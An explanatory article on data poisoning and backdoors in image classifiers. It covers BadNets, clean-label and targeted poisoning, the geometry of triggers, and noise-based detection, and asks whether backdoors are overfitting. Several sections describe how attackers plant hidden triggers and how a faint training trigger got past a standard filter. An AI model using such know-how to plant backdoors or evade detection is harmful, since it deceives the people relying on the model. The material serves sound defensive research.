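# Data poisoning and backdoors in image classifiers, and how to tell them from overfitting

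## Backdoors, decision boundaries and overfitting

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or the kinds of traffic sign. Most are neural networks that learn from a training set, a large collection of images labelled with the correct class. Someone who can alter part of the training set can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an image contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored traffic-sign classifier may recognise ordinary stop signs as well as any other classifier, but classify a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Altering the training data in this way is called data poisoning. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call it the most intensively studied way of planting a backdoor in a vision model, though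 an attacker with access to the finished network may also edit it directly.

A suspect classifier may contain a backdoor, it may be overfitted, which is a common fault that involves no attacker, or it may have nothing wrong with it. Researchers have often linked backdoors to overfitting. The link would be useful for diagnosis, because checks for overfitting are well established and take little compute.

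### From pixels to a decision

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. A classifier is a function F that takes the list x and returns one score for each class, F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The function depends on the network's weights, which often number in the millions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the scores are from the labels, added up over the training set. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write the loss of a poisoned training set as two sums, one over the clean images and one over the poisoned ones. An unsuspecting trainer minimises both together, by the same procedure as for clean data.

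If images had only two pixels, every possible image would be a point on a sheet of paper, with the brightness of one pixel measured across and the other measured upwards. Colouring each point by the class the classifier predicts there would divide the sheet into regions. The lines where two colours meet are the decision boundary, and the decision surface is the overall shape of the regions and boundaries. Real images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nobody can draw their decision surface. The two-dimensional version can also mislead, because with so many dimensions an image may be far from the boundary in almost every direction and very close to it in a few.

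The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive for the predicted class and shrinks to zero at the decision boundary. The distance to the boundary is how much the pixels must change before the image crosses it. Distance differs from margin because multiplying every score by ten would make every margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

### Overfitting and memorisation

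A classifier overfits when it learns details of the training set that do not hold for new data from the same source. On the sheet of paper, an overfitted boundary bends around single training images, perhaps leaving a small island of one colour around a mislabelled dot, where a smoother line would classify new images better. The usual symptom is higher accuracy on the training images than on held-out images, which come from the same source but were not used in training.

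A classifier that gets every training image right has not necessarily overfitted; to tell, we have to compare its accuracy on training and test images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and between 86% and 89% on the test images, depending on the settings. Then they replaced all the training labels with random ones, so that there was no pattern linking images to labels, and retrained the network. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

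The picture on paper makes this less strange, because the training images determine the colour of the sheet only at their own dots. When there are far more weights than images, many functions agree at every dot and differ everywhere else, so the classifier's quality depends on which one training produces. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for simple linear models, the standard procedure (stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the weights) always ends at a solution with small weights, which acts as a restraint. It is unsettled how far such explanations apply to deep networks, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the harmless perfect fit as a puzzle.

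Memorisation is a narrower notion, and it applies to one training example at a time. A model has memorised an example if it gets the example right only because that example was in the training set. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, put a number on it:

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with example i] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without it]

Here h is the trained model, xᵢ the image and yᵢ its label, and the probability is over the randomness of training. If models trained with a photograph classify it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 20% of the time, its memorisation value is 0.75. Computing this exactly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained a few thousand models on random 70% subsets of the data and, for each image, compared the models trained with it to those trained without it.

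On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. Some were mislabelled or outliers, but many were just unusual. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. So memorisation can help a model on new images, which overfitting by definition does not. Feldman (2019) had proposed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this is because rare kinds of image have too few examples for a model to learn them in any other way.

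### The BadNets experiment

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out the first well-known backdoor experiment, using handwritten digits and traffic signs. They assumed a user who pays someone to train a network, or downloads one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on the user's own held-out images. An attacker therefore has to supply a network that passes this test and that the attacker can still control afterwards.

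For the digits, they used an ordinary small network with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, where the clean images are always dark. They added the trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies the label they wanted, and trained the network on the original images and the copies together. The target class is the class the attacker wants triggered images to receive, and the poisoning rate is the share of altered images in the training set.

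The outcome of such an attack is measured by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is accuracy on held-out images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. Excluding images of the target class matters because, with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would score zero with the exclusion and 10% without it. Guo and colleagues exclude these images, but Abbasi and colleagues' formula covers the whole test set.

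Gu and colleagues tried every pairing of a source digit with a different target digit, 90 attacks in all. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, and in some cases it was slightly lower. Error on triggered images, counted against the attacker's labels, was at most 0.09%, so the attack success rate was above 99.9% every time. They also ran an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger sends each class to a different one, here each digit to the next. It succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images, and clean error was 0.48% against 0.50% for the honest network. (The commoner design in later work is the all-to-one attack, in which the trigger sends every class to the same target class.)

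The attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training data, the lowest share the authors mention. That many images would be hard to hide, but later attackers needed far fewer. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition, also from 2017, that used black-framed glasses as the trigger. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at a poisoning rate of about 0.01%.

The traffic-sign experiment is closer to real use. It used 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

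| Trigger | Clean accuracy, average of classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the backdoored networks' average accuracy comparable to the honest network's, and a user who looked only at averages would probably agree. But accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by between 3.6 and 12 points. A user could notice this drop only by comparing the results with an honest network's, and somebody who has outsourced the training normally doesn't have one. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

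Held-out images do not expose the backdoor because none of them carries the trigger. In a theoretical study, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solved a model of a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two clouds of random points. They found that the change in clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoning rate, so halving the rate cuts the effect to about a quarter. An image classifier is far more complex than one neuron, but the result agrees with the digit experiments.

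BadNets is the basic form of the attack. A person looking through the training set could catch it, since a seven stamped with the trigger and labeled "one" is visibly wrong. In a clean-label attack, the altered images keep labels that look correct. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen test image without using a trigger.

### What an examiner may have

An examiner cannot measure the attack success rate directly, because that requires the trigger, which only the attacker knows. The other measurements available depend on what the examiner has access to.

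The training set is the most useful thing to have. An examiner can search it for odd images or labels, compare training accuracy with held-out accuracy, and retrain without the suspicious part. But usually only the party who trained the model has the training set, so examiners more often start from a finished model. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training.

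The tests an examiner can run also depend on access to the model's weights. With the weights, known as white-box access, the examiner can follow an image through the network layer by layer, calculate which small pixel changes would raise a given score, or modify the network and observe the effect. With black-box access, the examiner can only submit images and observe the outputs. If those outputs include scores for all the classes, the examiner can compute margins, which the name of the winning class alone does not allow.

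Most tests also need at least a few clean images, as a reference for normal behaviour or to add noise and candidate triggers to. Abad and colleagues describe having a trusted set of these images as a standard assumption of the field.

Papers on detection assume different combinations of these resources. *Neural Cleanse*, an early and influential paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, assumes that the examiner has the full network, a set of correctly labelled images and enough computing power to run searches on the network. *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes less. The examiner has a model from an untrusted supplier, in the form of an executable file, and a few clean images provided by the attacker. *ArcGen* (2025) assumes that the examiner sees only the probabilities the model gives to each class and has none of the training data, but knows roughly what kind of data it was and so can train clean and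 backdoored models for comparison.

### The overfitting hypothesis

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) were early to attribute poisoning to overfitting, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network to tell dogs from fish. A single altered image in the training set was enough to make the network misclassify a chosen test image. This worked for all 1,099 test images they tried, and average test accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. They argued that overfitting on all the training examples "is certain to occur" because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. But this was targeted poisoning in an unusually small training problem, so it does not show that a backdoor with a trigger works the same way.

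The usual source on backdoors specifically is Wang and colleagues (2019), who described a trigger as creating "shortcuts" between classes. If three classes A, B and C lie side by side along a line, an image of class C in a clean model has to move a long way along the line to reach A. Planting a backdoor with A as its target class adds, in effect, a new direction, the trigger dimension. Any image in B or C can then reach A by a short step in that direction, no longer than the size of the trigger.

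Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A new measure for overfitting and its implications for backdooring*, read this as a claim about overfitting, and called the view that backdoors rely on overfitting "a common claim" in the security of deep learning. They reasoned that if the shortcut is a product of overfitting, triggered images should lie close to the decision boundary, and a little random noise should change their predicted class. Their own measurements were the first to cast doubt on this prediction.

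The overfitting hypothesis still appears in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), which says that the attacker exploits the "excessive learning ability" of a network with more weights than it needs. But this is a claim about what a network could fit, and the random-label experiment showed that a network able to fit anything may still generalise well. A poisoned classifier could have any one of three properties without the others: excess capacity, a contorted decision boundary near triggered images, or worse performance on new images than on its training images. Overfitting is also not the only candidate explanation. Seddik and Seddik cite one line of work that relates backdoors to excess capacity and another that regards the trigger as a strong but spurious feature, which predicts the label in the poisoned data and which a network would learn much as it learns any other useful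 pattern.

If backdoors are a kind of overfitting, an examiner could treat a gap between training and held-out accuracy, or predictions that change under slight noise, as grounds for suspicion, and the absence of both as some reassurance. If they are not, an examiner relying on the same checks could clear a backdoored classifier and suspect one that was just badly trained.

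## How poisoned images move the decision boundary

A linear classifier's decision boundary is straight, so it cannot bend around a single training image. If a linear classifier can still have a backdoor, then backdoors do not depend on a contorted boundary. An example with three points in two dimensions is enough to determine whether it can.

### A backdoor with three points

Suppose a clean image of class + is at (1, 0) and a clean image of class − is at (−1, 0). The first coordinate, x₁, stands for whatever distinguishes the classes. The second, x₂, measures the trigger and is zero in every clean image. The vertical line x₁ = 0 leaves the widest gap between the classes, at a distance of 1 from each point.

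An attacker now copies the − image, adds a trigger of strength a, and labels the copy +. The copy sits at (−1, a), directly above the clean image it came from. The line

x₁ + (2/a)x₂ = 0

separates the classes again. Its left-hand side serves as the score for class +, and it equals 1 at both + points and −1 at the − point. All three points lie at the same distance from the line, 1/√(1 + 4/a²), and no other line leaves a wider gap.

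| Trigger strength a | Tilt of the line from vertical | Distance from the line to the nearest point |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoned point | 0° | 1.00 |
| 1 | 63° | 0.45 |
| 3 | 34° | 0.83 |
| 10 | 11° | 0.98 |

With a weak trigger, the decision boundary has to rotate a long way to pass between the clean image and its copy, and it ends up close to both. With a strong trigger, it hardly moves. Adding the trigger raises any image's score by 2, which moves a − image across the boundary and keeps a + image, now with a score of 3, on the + side. This is an all-to-one backdoor that contains the shortcut Wang and colleagues described, and the boundary is still straight.

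In an all-to-all attack, the trigger must also send class + to class −, so the attacker adds a fourth point at (1, a) labelled −. No straight line can then separate the classes. The two + points, (1, 0) and (−1, a), have the same midpoint, (0, a/2), as the two − points, (−1, 0) and (1, a). A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so the score at (0, a/2) would have to be both positive and negative.

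More classes do not help. If every class has its own linear score, a fixed trigger changes the scores by the same amounts whatever the image. To turn zeros into ones it must raise the score for "one" by more than the score for "zero", and so on round the circle, until it must raise "zero" by more than "nine". No set of numbers does that. The small network in the BadNets experiment managed an all-to-all attack on digits because its earlier layers are non-linear, so the trigger's effect can depend on the digit. (How much spare capacity this takes is a separate matter.)

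So the kind of attack decides whether the boundary must be non-linear, and for the commoner all-to-one attack it need not be.

### The same geometry in thousands of dimensions

An example with three data points shows only that a linear classifier can have a backdoor. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when a linear classifier learns from thousands of noisy images with thousands of pixels each.

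In this model, the clean images of the two classes form two clouds, centred on μ and −μ, with the same spread in every direction. The attacker takes a share φ of the training set, all from class −, adds a trigger αv to each image, and changes its label to +. The trigger has a fixed direction v, of length one, and a strength α. The trainer then fits weights θ by minimising the loss plus a penalty on large weights. The number of pixels, p, and the number of images, n, grow together in a fixed ratio κ = p/n, whereas textbook analysis often assumes far more images than pixels. The trigger direction is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the class centres, which is roughly true of a patch in the corner of an image.

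The outcome depends mainly on the class weight, h_μ = θ·μ, and the trigger weight, h_v = θ·v. In the three-point example these are 1 and 2/a. With σ for the random spread of the scores and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes ½ at zero, the formulas are:

clean accuracy = Φ(h_μ/σ)

attack success rate = Φ((α_test·h_v − h_μ)/σ)

The strength at test time, α_test, is separate from the training strength α because the attacker usually has less control over it. The attacker can add anything to a training image, but a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large.

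One might expect a stronger training trigger to give a stronger backdoor. Flynn and colleagues proved that for a fixed test trigger the success rate rises, peaks and then falls. For the squared loss, which penalises the squared error of the score, the trigger weight is approximately

h_v(α) = Aα/(B + Cα²)

where A, B and C do not depend on α. At small α it grows in proportion to α. The poisoned images then look like ordinary − images with wrong labels, and there are too few of them to leave much imprint. At large α it shrinks as 1/α, like the slope 2/a in the small example. A tiny weight on the trigger direction is by then enough to put the poisoned images deep inside class +. For losses such as the logistic loss, the loss is almost flat there, so training has no reason to increase the weight further. Adding more poisoned images does not always help the attacker either. It increases the trigger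 weight when the trigger is weak and can decrease it when the trigger is strong.

Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the trigger used in training. Weakly triggered images act as label noise and reduce the class weight h_μ, which climbs back towards its unpoisoned value as the trigger gets stronger. With unlimited data, this would not affect accuracy, because shrinking all the weights together does not move the boundary. But weights learned from a finite sample also contain random noise that does not shrink with h_μ, so when h_μ is smaller, the noise is larger relative to it and accuracy falls. Flynn and colleagues attribute about 20% of the variance in the scores of a classifier of real photographs to this noise, and less than 0.5% to the trigger. The noise is close to what people usually mean by overfitting, and a clean model has it too.

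They also found that the most damaging trigger lies along the direction in which clean images vary least. That direction helps little in classifying clean images, so training on them doesn't prevent the classifier from giving it a large weight.

To test these predictions, they used the aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, about 9,600 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, and poisoned 5% of them. The trigger was a 2-by-2 patch in the top left corner. At test time it had length 0.5, or about 14% of the brightness range for each of its values. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, followed the predicted curves closely. They then trained a ResNet-18, a common deep network, 25 times for each setting. It showed the same rise in clean accuracy, peak in attack success, and weakness along low-variance directions. Because a linear model also produces these patterns, they are not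 evidence that the network's decision boundary was curved, but the ResNet's results matched only in shape, so they don't show that the boundary was straight either.

The assumption that the trigger is unrelated to the classes matters for diagnosis. Seddik and Seddik calculated how often a trigger succeeds on an unpoisoned single-neuron model whose decision boundary can be a parabola or, as a special case, a straight line. If the trigger has nothing in common with the class signal, its success rate equals the model's ordinary error rate. If it shares some of the target class's signal, a strong enough version succeeds nearly every time, but they do not count this as a backdoor.

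### How a deep network learns the trigger

In most deep classifiers, the earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer is linear, so it separates the classes with flat boundaries in feature space. The picture on paper therefore still applies, with features in place of pixels. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) measures the analogue of the direction v by subtracting the average features of clean images from the average features of the same images with the trigger. The difference is the direction in which the trigger moves images, on average, from the clean region towards the backdoor region. This method requires the trigger.

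Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyzed how the weights of a two-layer network change during training on poisoned images. Each image consists of separate patches, one containing a class feature and the rest noise, and the attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger. In a training step, the weights move in the directions of the class features and the noise, as in clean training, but also in the direction of the trigger. Because the poisoned images have wrong labels, they interfere somewhat with learning the class features, so they must be a small share of the training set. If there are too few, however, the network takes too long to learn the trigger.

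In this model, the time needed to learn a pattern, whether a class feature or the trigger, is inversely proportional to how often it appears and to the cube of its strength. Suppose there are ten class features and 1% of the images carry the trigger. Each feature then appears about ten times as often as the trigger, so a trigger a little over twice as strong as a feature takes the same time to learn. A trigger stronger than that is learned before the features.

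A trigger gets into the data differently from a spurious feature, such as a background that happens to go with one class. The attacker flips the labels, poisons few images, and puts the trigger only on images from outside the target class. These differences affect how fast the network learns the trigger, but they don't suggest another kind of learning. Li and Liu nonetheless say that a trigger is "essentially different" from a spurious feature.

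### Training with one trigger strength and testing with another

The word overfitting also appears in research on triggers, with a different meaning. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained networks on triggers of one strength and tested them on triggers of other strengths, across seven attacks and four image datasets. They call it generalisation when a network trained on a faint trigger also responds to a stronger one, and overfitting when a network trained on a strong trigger ignores a fainter one.

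The table gives some of their attack success rates for a square patch on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%. An opacity of 1.0 is a solid patch. An attack success rate of about 10% means the trigger has no effect.

| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.4 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 16.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 25.9% |
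| 0.3 | 89.0% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.6 | 11.1% | 43.4% | 91.3% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| 0.8 | 10.4% | 14.4% | 53.8% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| 1.0 | 9.9% | 10.3% | 15.7% | 46.5% | 100.0% |

The three-point example gives nearly the same pattern. A line fitted to a trigger of strength a has slope 2/a, so a test trigger raises the score by 2·a_test/a. A − image crosses the boundary when that increase exceeds 1, so the threshold is half the training strength. In the last three rows of the table, success at half the training opacity is 43%, 54% and 47%, which is closer agreement than such a simple example would suggest. The first row shows the other end of the curve that Flynn and colleagues found, where the trigger is too weak to learn.

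The networks that failed on faint triggers responded to the full-strength trigger on nearly 100% of test images, which they had never seen. They failed because the trigger changed, not because the images were new, so this is not overfitting in the ordinary sense.

The geometric explanation has limits, because enlarging a patch moves its parts to other pixels and so makes it a different pattern rather than a stronger version of the same one. On CelebA, a collection of larger face photographs, a network trained with a bomb patch 8 pixels wide assigned 99.8% of images to the target class when the test patch was also 8 pixels wide, but only 34% when it was 24 pixels wide. A patch with no effect would give about 28%.

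The mismatch is useful to an attacker. Lin and colleagues trained one network with half of its poisoned images at opacity 0.7 and half at 0.1. Its attack success rate never fell below 92.8% at any test opacity, while the best network trained at a single opacity fell to 10.6%. An attacker can also poison with a faint patch and attack with a solid one. When the training opacity was lowered from 0.9 to 0.4, one standard filter caught only 12.8% of the poisoned images, down from 98.6%, and a solid patch still succeeded 96.5% of the time. Clean accuracy tended to be lower with fainter triggers, as Flynn and colleagues' theory predicts, but it never fell by more than 2 points.

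### What a network has to learn for each kind of trigger

A **patch** puts the same values at the same few pixels in every poisoned image. If those pixels are normally dark, the patch changes each image in the same way, so a linear classifier can detect it by giving weight to those pixels. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, one filter that responds to the pattern may be enough to detect it.

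An **overlay** mixes a whole second picture t into the image x, giving x′ = (1 − α)x + αt. The original fades slightly, and the same faint picture covers every poisoned image. Each pixel carries very little evidence, so the network has to add it up across the image, but the overlay again adds a fixed direction. Lin and colleagues used overlays with opacities α between 1% and 30%. Adding a wave pattern to the image works much the same way.

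A **warp** bends the image slightly instead of adding a fixed pattern. It shifts edges a little but leaves a patch of clear sky unchanged, so the change in pixel values is different for every image. The network has to learn something about how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which a linear classifier on raw pixels is poorly suited to do. Compression and reduced colour depth, which some attackers use as triggers, also make changes that depend on what is in the image. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compression mostly failed on small traffic-sign images, which it barely altered.

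A **clean-label** trigger can take any of these forms, but the attacker adds it only to images that already belong to the target class. In the small example, the poisoned point is therefore (1, a), labelled +. The vertical line already classifies this point correctly at the full distance of 1, so the line with the widest gap does not tilt. Training by small steps still gives the trigger some weight, because the trigger is correlated with the label. Starting from zero, the first step sets the weights of x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 3 to a. But the image's own content already predicts the label, so the trigger has much less to add.

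Attackers have found two ways around this. Some weaken the image's own evidence by altering its pixels so that a network finds it hard to classify while a person still sees the correct class. In the two-dimensional picture, this moves the poisoned point from (1, a) towards (−1, a), where the line has to tilt again. Others choose a trigger that stands out. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the faint pattern that is largest relative to the natural variation of images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so under their assumptions this pattern is a checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel. They added it to 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel by at most 10 steps out of 255, and the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time. Their result agrees with Flynn and colleagues' finding about low-variance directions, but they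 derived the pattern without training any model.

### Poisoning images near a class border

Most attackers choose at random which images to poison. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) found that most of these images formed their own cluster in the backdoored network's feature space, separate from the clean images of the target class, whether the trigger was a patch or an overlay. The more typical an image was of its original class, the farther it ended up from the target class. They therefore proposed poisoning images for which a clean model has nearly equal confidence in the true class and the target class, so that the boundary has to change as little as possible.

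In these coordinates, this means starting from (−0.2, 0) instead of (−1, 0). The slope of the line drops from 2/a to 1.2/a, and for a trigger of strength 3 the tilt falls from 34° to 22°. This makes the backdoor less conspicuous, but it also leaves a smaller margin, because a typical − image with the trigger now scores only 0.2 instead of 1.

In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that exploits the ambiguous band between two classes, which they define as the set of feature vectors almost equally far from the two class averages. Few clean images fall in this band, so the boundary can shift within it without affecting many of them. They argue that the share of the band left outside the target class shrinks exponentially with the number of images in the band that an attacker relabels, and they report that five to ten such images bring over 95% of the band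 into the target class. They then optimise a faint overlay so that images carrying it, whatever their class, land close together in the space between the classes.

With this trigger, they poisoned 0.01% of the training set, which is five images for CIFAR-10. The attack on a ResNet-18 succeeded 99.4% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The attack also worked when they had designed the trigger on a different network from the victim's.

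Some of the claims around this result are too strong. Feng and colleagues state that clean accuracy falls by less than half a point, but their own results for TinyImageNet, a harder set with more classes, include drops of up to 7.6 points. They also report that a plain patch needs a 7% poisoning rate to pass 90% success, while Lin and colleagues got almost 100% at 5%. And they say that a relabelled image near the boundary shifts the network's weights about ten times as much as one from the interior of a class, which seems to conflict with the argument by He and colleagues that images near the boundary disturb the model least. Both may be right, because Feng and colleagues measured how much a single image shifts the weights, while He and colleagues measured how visible the finished attack is. In either case, the optimised trigger carries every image most of the way to the boundary before the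 boundary itself moves, so the boundary only has to shift slightly.

### Targeted poisoning: one image and no trigger

To get a chosen image t misclassified without altering it, Shafahi and colleagues start from an ordinary image b of the class they want t to receive. With f(x) for the features of x just before the last layer, they search for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

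The first term pulls x towards the chosen image in feature space, and the second keeps x looking like b to a person. An honest labeller then gives x the same label as b, which is correct. If the network learns to classify x correctly, it may also give the chosen image that label, because the two have nearly the same features.

The dogs-and-fish experiment retrained only the last layer, so the features could not change and the flat boundary in feature space had to turn. It turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. The retrained networks put the chosen image in the wrong class with a median confidence of 99.6%.

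A single poisoned image failed to get the target image misclassified when all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network were retrained. The decision boundary in the final layer hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed until the poisoned image had the features of its own class again, while the target image's features stayed about the same. Before any poisoning, the network had 100% accuracy on its training images and 74.5% on test images, so it was badly overfitted by the usual check, but this did not make it easy to poison with one image.

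To succeed, Shafahi and colleagues had to stop the network from separating the chosen image and the poisoned ones. They made 50 poisoned images from different originals and blended the chosen image into each at 30% opacity. The attack then worked about 60% of the time when the chosen image was a bird and the wanted label was dog. For chosen aeroplanes the rate was 53%, or 70% if they picked those the network classified with the least confidence. Training moved the chosen image's features across the final layer's decision boundary, while the boundary itself turned by only fractions of a degree.

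How much the decision boundary moves depends on whether it is measured in feature space or image space. In feature space, it turned by 23 degrees in one experiment and hardly at all in the other. In image space, it passed to the other side of the chosen image whenever an attack succeeded. An examiner who compared only the last layers of a clean and a poisoned network could miss the change in image space entirely.

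### Fitting one image and learning a rule

In the simplest targeted attack, someone who controls the labels puts the target image itself into the training set with the wrong label, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. A network that fits this example learns nothing from it that is true of other images, which is overfitting in the strict sense. It is also memorisation as Feldman and Zhang define it, since a network trained without the image would not give it that label. The clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues is less direct, but the network still fits an isolated exception, and the attacker gets only one image misclassified.

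In a backdoor attack, the training set mixes ordinary images with triggered images that carry the attacker's label. The attack success rate is in effect the network's accuracy on new triggered images, counting the attacker's label as correct. When it is 99%, the network has learned a rule that holds for images it has never seen. The rule is malicious and false about what the pictures show, but the network has generalised correctly from systematically false labels. It does not have to memorise individual poisoned images. If one of several hundred is removed from the training set, the network still learns from the rest to give that image the attacker's label.

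A classifier can also memorise a poisoned example and generalise from it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example, if strong enough, will with high probability plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. No other training example carries the trigger, so the classifier gets this one right only because it was in the training set, which is what memorisation means. The same trigger also works on inputs the classifier has never seen.

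## Measuring the decision surface around an image

A high attack success rate does not show the shape of the decision surface around triggered images. Grosse and colleagues added noise to images and counted the predicted classes to test whether triggered images lie close to the decision boundary, as the overfitting hypothesis predicts.

### Noise entropy

The measurement needs one image, with or without a label, and a noise level σ. It has four steps:

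1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Repeat this 250 times to get 250 noisy copies of the image.
2. Submit the copies to the classifier and note the predicted class of each.
3. For every class i, calculate Aᵢ, the share of the copies that received that class.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, W = −Σ Aᵢ ln Aᵢ.

If all 250 copies receive the same class, W is 0. If 200 receive one class and 50 another, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and W = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). With ten classes, W is largest when the copies are split evenly, at 2.30 nats. W does not depend on whether the predictions are correct, so a network that classifies every noisy copy of a cat as a dog also has a W of 0. The examiner needs only black-box access that returns the predicted class.

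If the boundary is flat, W can be converted into the image's distance d from it. A noisy copy crosses the boundary if the noise component toward it exceeds d, which has probability Φ(−d/σ) regardless of the number of pixels. With a split of 200 to 50, the image is about 0.84σ from the boundary. At 3σ, only about one copy in 740 crosses, so most images at that distance would have a W of exactly 0. The noise level σ therefore limits how far away a boundary can be detected.

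Taking more than 250 noisy copies made little difference in Grosse and colleagues' tests, but the number of images mattered more. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, the average W shifted by more than 0.4 between random draws of 25 test images. With 250 images, the largest shift was about 0.05.

### From overfitting to smoothness

In June 2020, Grosse and colleagues presented W as a measure of overfitting. They argued that an overfitted boundary is irregular, so adding noise to a test image often moves it across the boundary. A network may also overfit in one part of image space and not in another, which a single accuracy figure for the whole test set would not show.

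They had reasonable evidence for this. With very faint noise, predictions varied less around training images than around test images, both for a small Fashion-MNIST network and for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then followed 15 Fashion-MNIST networks through training. Some were trained normally, and others had a backdoor. Some were trained on images altered to fool them, which tends to reduce overfitting, and some had first fitted random labels, which increases it. The gap between training and test accuracy was smallest for the networks trained on altered images and largest for those that had first fitted random labels, and W on clean test images gave the same order. On both measures, the backdoored networks were close to the ordinary ones.

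Testing with noise around clean images detected overfitting but not backdoors. This is discouraging for an examiner, because that test is the part of the study that does not require the trigger.

Grosse and colleagues measured W for 25 test images with and without a trigger that worked more than 99% of the time. Adding the trigger made W consistently low, most clearly when the noise was strong. The network gave nearly every noisy copy the target class. If triggered images lay near the boundary, W should have risen. The researchers concluded that backdoors "rely on underfitting".

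"Underfitting" is an odd word for this. A model normally underfits when it is too simple to capture even its training data, and a network that assigns over 99% of triggered images to the target class has captured the attacker's pattern very well. The measurement shows that predictions around triggered images are stable. *Backdoor Smoothing*, the later version of the paper, describes the decision surface as smoother around images with a working trigger than around ordinary ones.

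The two versions also consider different attackers. The first version has two threat models. In one, the attacker can insert only about 250 images into a training set of more than 50,000, and in the other, the attacker trains the network and poisons 15% of the data. The later version has three threat models and tests whether better triggers produce smoother surroundings. On CIFAR-10, under one threat model, the correlation between W and attack success was −0.5 by Kendall's measure, which compares rankings, and −0.77 by Pearson's, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line. On Fashion-MNIST, under another threat model, the figures were −0.49 and −0.58. Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of −0.5 means that the more successful trigger has the lower W in three out of four pairs of triggers. Some correlation is expected, because a trigger that fails on some images probably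 moves others only just across the boundary.

Grosse and colleagues also tried W as a detector. They applied five patterns to each of 12 networks, three clean and nine backdoored, and used statistical tests comparing W with and without the pattern to detect whether the network had trained on it. They scored the tests by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best test reached 0.99 on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the data poisoned, and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST with only 250 poisoned images.

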